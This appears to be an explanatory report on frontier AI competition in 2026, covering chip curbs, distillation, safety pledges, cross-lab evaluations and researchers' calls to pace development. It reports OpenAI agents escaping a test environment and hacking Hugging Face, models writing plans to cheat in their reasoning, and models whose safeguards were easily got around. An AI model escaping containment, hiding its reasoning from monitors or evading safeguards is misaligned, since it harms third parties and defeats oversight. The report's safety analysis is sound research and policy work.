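The companies that got close to the frontier may have had help from their rivals' models. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture.

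In autumn 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and American labs made their models' answers harder to copy. Neither change affected China's supply of researchers, so the resulting delays are some of the best evidence on whether chips, American models' answers or researchers were scarce. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by the Business Times, describes the consequences.

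- Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.
- Moonshot has brought out a major model about every six months. It expects that to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, because capacity inside China could not make up the difference.

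Money didn't remove the obstacle. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion) by selling shares in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Four months later, the company was behind schedule.

The report relies on anonymous sources, and most of the delay is still a forecast. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the barriers to distillation to slow smaller updates first, while limits on remote computing would hurt the large training runs that give a flagship model its basic abilities.

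Chips are not an absolute barrier either. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems built around its processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA also interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. He says Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas data centres.

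Chips therefore seem to limit how good China's best models can be. But a shortage of experts may still limit how many labs can lead. If a lab slows down when it loses access to a rival's answers, it was relying on discoveries the rival's researchers made.

### How far behind on cyber tasks

Broad indices mix many skills, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined one dangerous skill, hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, finds that the best Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

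The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro.

The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, without help. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released.

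AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack active defenders. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may slightly underrate them. It also warns against applying the estimate to other skills.

The estimate looks backwards, which is its most important limit for counting contenders. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched Opus 4.6, which predates both. That four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 doesn't mean Z.ai would match Mythos Preview four months after its release. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart supports this. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according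 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What many rivals did to prices, releases and safeguards

Chinese labs had many domestic rivals, and their prices were low. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Building the site cost $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Claude Fable 5.

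Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese firms have kept competing hard on price even as their models have grown past a trillion parameters. Alibaba owns stakes in several of its competitors, but this evidently didn't lead to the restraint that economists sometimes expect from shared owners. Domestic rivalry can't be the only cause of low prices, though, because OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35 in the same test. Trailing labs usually have to charge less, however many there are.

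Chinese labs have also released models quickly. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 in June to GLM-5.4 in November, and Moonshot has kept to its six-month schedule. The leading American labs released models at least as often, so the larger number of Chinese firms doesn't seem to have led them to release models faster than a smaller group would.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of China's final safety standard, the translators doubted that China could enforce the stricter parts, given the industry's "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few, but complied when AISI asked again. Developers may be racing too fast to spend time on safeguards. A simpler explanation would also fit both results, which is that developers gain little from safeguards that users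 can remove once they have the weights.

Some Chinese developers have signed international safety pledges, but China's regulatory system gives them little reason to report to the public. Companies file self-assessments with the 2022 algorithm registry separately from the material they intend to publish, so they can satisfy the regulator without telling anyone else what they found.

### One government over many firms

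In Gan's model, a common rule on research removes most of the pressure to race, however many labs there are. If the government could impose such a rule on every Chinese lab, their number would matter much less. The CAC already decides which services may launch, and Merits & Tree reports that it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign.

Beijing also has growing power over what Chinese labs give away. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models and computing clusters. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered for open release and overseas licensing, and that most AI technology would remain exportable. If Beijing tightened these controls, new labs outside China could find it harder to enter the field, because they rely on Chinese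 open-weight models.

So far the state has used its power mainly to control content and exports, and has encouraged more companies to build models. More than 14 provincial-level regions had contributed to developing large models by 2023. According to El Financiero, Beijing did not seem ready to slow down in the autumn of 2026. The doubts of CSET's translators apply here too, since a limit on research will be harder to enforce on dozens of developers than on three.

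## Who signed the safety commitments and how much they promised

A government can impose a rule on every lab in its territory, but not on every lab at the frontier. Since 2023 the labs have instead made voluntary commitments, public pledges that no law requires them to make or keep. The lists of signatories can be used to test the claim that a small group agrees more easily than a large one. A commitment's breadth is the share of the relevant firms that sign it, and its depth is how much it demands beyond what they would do anyway. If the claim is right, commitments with fewer signatories should be deeper.

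### The lists

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to President Biden's White House. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models' weights (parameters) from theft, and report publicly on what the models could do. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

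The British and South Korean governments announced a different set of pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu, now Z.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

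Every Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company policy that sets thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explains how the company will stay below them. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

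In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models, be open about the models' abilities and limits, and work on safety research.

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on the makers of the most capable models whether or not they sign. About two dozen companies signed within weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

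The shortest list of signatories dates from September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers a company sets up under the accord: internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

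The table uses a cutoff of about six months for contenders, which is a rough judgement for the earlier rows. DeepSeek is a borderline case in 2024 and 2025.

| Commitment | Signatories | Contenders among them | Contenders missing | Main promises | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | None | Red-teaming, information sharing, security, public reporting | None |
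| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | None | Published framework with thresholds; no development or deployment if risks can't be kept below them | Frameworks open to public reading, no penalty |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 | DeepSeek | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Red-teaming, openness about limits, safety research | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | About two dozen | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; xAI in part | DeepSeek | Framework that meets set criteria | EU regulator, with fines under the AI Act |
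| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Moonshot, Z.ai | Internal controls, checking team, outside auditor, board committee | Each company's own auditor, no penalty |

### Signing from a distance

A signature binds a company only if its models fall within the commitment's definitions, which exempted many signatories. The July 2023 pledges covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4 as one of the examples, so they did not cover a new Inflection model that fell short of GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope in September to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Even a company far behind the leaders then had to red-team each new flagship.

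The list of signatories more than doubled while the text became more demanding for the firms that joined, so there was no trade-off between breadth and depth. But as Wang and colleagues add, some signatories largely do not develop models, and a promise to guard model weights requires little of them.

The Seoul signatories went back to a frontier definition, so their promises apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Naver, IBM and Samsung could safely promise never to deploy an intolerably dangerous frontier model because they had no frontier model, and in practice they only had to produce a document.

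Signing required little, which is probably the main reason firms far from the frontier signed. It also put them on a list with OpenAI and Google. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, warned in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) that firms could benefit from the reputation without following through. The host governments also wanted a long list. The UK government's press release emphasized that signatories came from the United States, China and the Middle East, and two Korean companies signed at a summit that South Korea co-hosted. Signing could require so little that Inflection did it two months after Microsoft had hired its co-founders and most of its staff.

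These signatures would still matter if they bound a lab that was behind and later caught up. xAI was behind the leaders in May 2024 and level with them by July 2025. It published a framework, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), no procedure links a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision. The *Index* gave Meta, which returned to the frontier in 2026, a C− for its framework. Z.ai was within six months of the leader by July 2026 and had published no framework. The Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it isn't neutral, though seven outside experts did the grading.

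Moonshot, which had never signed the commitments at Seoul, came closer to the lead than Z.ai that summer. Even a long list of signatories can miss some of the contenders two years later.

### Who kept the White House pledges

The White House did not appoint anyone to check whether companies kept their 2023 pledges. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the signatories' press offices to ask what the companies had done.

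Wang and colleagues checked more systematically, splitting the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text and searching all 16 companies' publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent.

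A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Most of the pledges did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft, so the zeros that 11 of the 16 received for protecting model weights may overstate how badly they did. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on the pledge to mark AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such models received full marks.

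The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45. Both groups had over 15 months to act, and the first had two months more, so Wang and colleagues suspect the pledges were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, the higher scores don't show that a smaller group kept its promises better. Inflection signed alongside the leaders and scored 37 percent, no better than the weakest of the September signatories.

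The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, did better, averaging 74 percent against 41 for the other ten. Membership earned credit on one of the 30 indicators, sharing information about risks, which accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 33-point gap. The Forum's technical guidance may have helped its members keep their promises, but it is at least as likely that members scored higher because the companies with the most safety staff were the ones that founded and joined it.

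The scores also give a rough idea of which promises went beyond existing practice. Companies were slowest to keep promises that gave outsiders access. All 16 reported on their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

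### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check, since a company either has a public framework or doesn't. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. About a month after the Paris deadline, it showed 11 companies with a framework and seven without. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the same month, included a twelfth framework, from Nvidia. xAI's framework was still a draft.

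In December 2025, METR still counted 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published one, and neither had Inflection, Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework.

The leading labs of 2024 all kept this promise, but it demanded little of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first compared such policies that year and found that three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had detailed public commitments with the elements that Seoul required. The other 13 original signatories had to write something new, but most had no model to which the clause against deploying a dangerous frontier model could apply.

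A company can also publish a framework that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would score 51 percent.

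Aviation had decades to develop its rules, so the AI industry's youth explains some of the shortfall. It doesn't excuse the gap between 18 and 51, because each of the practices involved has already been promised by at least one AI company. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most qualified big decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could allow them all to lower their standards together, as could the clauses that let a lab loosen its rules when rivals don't follow.

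Anthropic scored 80 percent on the White House pledges but 34 percent in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, who judged what companies had written rather than what they had done. The two scales also differ, but the comparison still suggests that a company can easily satisfy a loosely worded promise while remaining far from the standard of a mature industry.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. That may not breach the Seoul commitments, because the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change in public. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened a framework without a clear justification, and without one an outsider can't tell a sensible adjustment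 from a retreat.

### Whether shorter lists promised more

The six companies that signed the 2026 accord promised less than they had in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories, 16 at first and later 20, promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. In the 2026 accord, the six promised controls and audits, but they set no common threshold and did not commit to stopping.

The wording makes the difference look larger than it is. Twenty companies could promise to stop because each set its own thresholds. The accord's promises are less drastic but may still have required some companies to change. Seven of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read gave internal auditors no role. All six accord signatories are among those 12 companies, so at least one of them had not previously promised to give internal auditors a role.

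Some of the 2023 pledges already called for third-party oversight of commercial AI systems, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The accord adds an evaluator who judges whether a company's controls work, which goes further than having outsiders attack a model. But it establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One signatory could pay for a rigorous audit and another for a lenient one, and both would have met their commitments. Even good audits would not slow the race in Gan's model.

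Every American lab then at the frontier accepted the EU Code's safety obligations, so the Code supports the idea of a trade-off less than it first seems to. It was the most demanding of these commitments. Meta did not sign it, and xAI accepted the chapter on safety but objected to those on transparency and copyright, though both signed the much lighter accord 14 months later. But Meta had fallen behind the frontier by the summer of 2025, while xAI had just reached it. The labs that accepted the safety obligations would have faced similar duties under the AI Act if they had refused, so signing added fewer obligations than the same promise would have without a law.

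In all these cases, only a few contenders had to agree. Three were on the White House and Seoul lists, and five signed the accord. The lists varied in length mainly because of firms that were not at the frontier, so these cases don't test whether three labs can agree on more than seven can. But if a small field were enough to produce deep promises, the three leaders of 2023 and 2024 should have made them. They promised mostly what they already did or could define for themselves, as Stigler would have expected of rivals who can't easily see whether the others are cheating.

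No list of signatories has included the leading labs of both the United States and China. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, and it was far from the frontier then. It got close in 2026, but the next American agreement did not include it.

### From pledge to law

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that several people considered the pledges a good first step. They said the pledges were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules tried out. By that reasoning, even a weak or vague promise could be worth having because of the law that follows it.

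Little has followed in Washington. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that the Biden administration was preparing an executive order and pursuing bipartisan legislation when it announced the 2023 pledges. Biden issued the order in October 2023 and Trump rescinded it in 2025, though Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the pledges. Three years after the first list, the signatories of the accord again left open whether its measures should become law.

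They also disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will be a substitute for a law rather than a step toward one. The federal government also reviews frontier systems under an executive order of June 2026, but companies take part voluntarily and the framework was secret, which made it of little use as a public prototype. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was among those asking Trump in September to release it.

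The defenders have a better case in Europe and California. Safety frameworks began as the policies of three companies, spread to nine more after Seoul, and then became legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories of the EU Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. Legislators probably found it easier to require a document that a dozen companies had already shown they could write.

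These laws also reached companies that had resisted. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, xAI and the three leading labs published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Meta did so even though it had refused to sign the Code. Among these five firms, the laws have had broader reach than any voluntary commitment.

The laws have done less to deepen the commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 15 minutes. Because the fine depends on what the company wrote, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The Code avoids part of this problem because the criteria for a framework come from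 outside the company and a regulator reads the result.

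## Researchers as a channel between rival labs

Many leading AI researchers have trained together or worked for the same labs. If only a few people can lead the training of a frontier model, most of them probably know each other. Scarce talent could therefore make cooperation between labs easier, even though it doesn't seem to determine how many labs there are.

A researcher who finds a new way to make models misbehave can warn a former colleague at another lab without waiting for a contract. People with similar training are more likely to agree on what counts as dangerous, which rivals must do before they can agree on a rule. Staff at several labs can press their employers for the same change at the same time, so no lab has to concede alone.

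The same ties can make a race closer, because people who change jobs bring training methods with them as well as warnings. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows who is ahead, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful.

### Experts who share a view

Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with a common problem.

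In this theory, governments that face a problem they don't understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, turn to experts. If experts in different countries hold the same beliefs, they give similar advice, and the governments start to see their interests in similar ways. Experts who gain posts in ministries and international bodies can make this shared view last.

Haas wrote about states, but labs also face dangers that nobody fully understands. Researchers are best able to turn "develop carefully" into the kind of clear common policy that Stigler thought rivals needed.

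Haas did not expect experts to overcome power. He cites G. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War. They could agree only on matters far from the political fight, whereas the pace of development is central to the rivalry between labs. The evidence for Haas's theory is also thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research examined single cases, usually groups of scientists. A single case can't show what governments would have done without the experts.

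### A joint paper on how models reason

Reasoning models write out their steps in what is called a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that this gives developers an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour. Another program can read the steps and flag a plan to cheat, which models sometimes state openly ("Let's hack"). On hard enough tasks, models of the current design have to use the written steps as working memory, so at least some of their reasoning appears there.

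Labs could easily lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. If they train a model to make its written reasoning look harmless, that reasoning may stop reflecting how the model reaches its answers. Researchers are also working on designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. A lab that adopted a stronger but unreadable design would gain an edge, and its rivals would be under pressure to follow. A norm among researchers might prevent this small version of the race.

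The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked for Google DeepMind, six for OpenAI, five for Anthropic and one for Meta. One lead author worked for AISI and the other for Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Having leads from outside the labs may have made it easier for rivals to join. Six authors came from AISI, which gave the group the kind of presence in government that Haas had in mind.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on ways to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. They worded the request loosely, accepting, for example, that a lab might rightly give up some readability for a better-behaved model. They wrote as individuals, not for their employers.

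The paper did lead to more research. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) offers an easy-to-run test of whether a reader can follow a model's written steps and whether those steps contain the reasoning that matters. Any capable language model can run it. Restraint would mean turning down a stronger design to keep a model's reasoning readable, and outsiders can't tell whether any lab has done that.

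### Two labs test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of its outer safety filters so that the other could test the model itself. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and usually a direct request was enough. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but their safeguards were easier to get around than those of o3 and o4-mini. In a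 test for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

Both companies therefore published some results that favoured a close competitor. It is less clear what they changed afterwards. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had found. But it released GPT-5 only about a month after the tests ended, and it said the findings mostly matched its existing priorities. Bowman and colleagues said the work had helped Anthropic improve its tests, some of which it was releasing for others to use.

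The exercise covered only models already released, so it would not have revealed a lab that was secretly racing. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, the kind of reasoning Korbak and colleagues had just urged developers to keep readable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer labs can hide new models, and checking released ones doesn't shorten that time.

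### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Informal warnings reach only the people a researcher happens to know. The Frontier Model Forum has tried to make such warnings routine. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deal that all its members signed in March 2025. The deal lets them share information about flaws such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

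Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information they receive under its agreement only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This should reassure a lab that a rival won't use its warning to improve a product. The agreement doesn't require anyone to slow down after learning that a competitor's model has become dangerous.

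Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but gave no example that an outsider could check.

In the best-documented use of the channel, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked together to detect Chinese competitors copying their models by distillation, as Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The purpose is commercial as well as protective, since US officials estimate that such copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Cooperation was easy because all three labs gained from it and none had to hold back in competing with the others.

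The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

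The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories worked for at least nine firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Many were senior, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

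The list shows how small this circle of researchers is. At least seven of the first 20 people shown on the statement's website had left OpenAI and were working at Anthropic, Meta or Thinking Machines. Five of the 20 had written or endorsed the 2025 paper on reasoning.

The organisers attracted so many people by asking for little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who strongly supported the statement, noted that it separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers. Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

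John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave the best reason to think that even a modest statement could matter. He said it helped establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, each lab will hold back if it expects the others to, so a private preference for a slower pace isn't enough. Each lab can learn something about the others from a public list with names from every leading American lab. But signers gave up little by signing, and a lab can race even if many of its scientists would rather it didn't.

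In their immediate responses, OpenAI agreed that development might have to be paced, Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said in a podcast released the same day that the industry might have to slow down to let society prepare.

He may have been responding to a security breach rather than to the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The chief executives made their own proposals for a slower pace in September, after more had become known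 about the attack.

### Asilomar and Pugwash

Biologists once went further than the signatories of 2026 by stopping some of their own work. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976.

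The biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Many at Asilomar ran their own laboratories, so they could carry out what they had agreed. A public agency funded much of the American work and could attach conditions to its grants. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so there was also little money to lose.

The Pugwash meetings are a closer match for a field in which researchers don't make the decisions. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as private individuals and could not commit their governments.

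At the meetings and through other channels, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, still rejected that argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty's central ideas to American arms-control experts. The US government adopted those ideas as its basis for negotiating, and they spread to the Soviet Union.

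Adler describes these experts as several factions that shared some common ground, which suggests that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could succeed despite their disagreements. The timing is less encouraging, because the treaty came 15 years after the first Pugwash meeting, whereas the 2026 signatories thought their employers might be close to automating AI research.

The signatories also followed Pugwash in asking a government to act. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved, which is closer to Asilomar. Some of the signatories run labs, so they are better placed to do this than the Pugwash scientists were, but they also answer to investors.

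### Secrets, lawyers and recruiters

Confidentiality agreements limit what researchers can tell each other. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). An agreement that keeps a researcher from warning the public presumably also keeps her from warning a friend at a rival lab. Labs have the most reason to guard the capabilities of their unreleased models, which is also the information rivals would most need to keep a pact on the pace of development.

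Legal concerns slow the official channels too. The Forum worked for about a year with its members' experts and counsel before the members signed the 2025 agreement. Its executive director told Congress in June 2026 that companies still needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A joint limit on development speed would need far more legal care than an agreement to share jailbreaks.

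Recruiting can sour relations between labs. When Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in June 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told his staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home. One of those researchers, Shengjia Zhao, became Meta's chief scientist for AI. A year later both men signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement, so the damage didn't prevent at least that much cooperation.

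### Weak ties to China

The reasoning paper had 41 authors, none of whom worked for a Chinese lab, and the Forum has no Chinese members. Staff at Chinese labs would also have found it hard to sign a statement addressed to the US government. Some personal ties do exist. About a quarter of the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers had some connection to the United States. But the American labs' best-documented joint work is an effort to catch Chinese labs copying them, which is a poor place to start building trust.

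### Sway over executives

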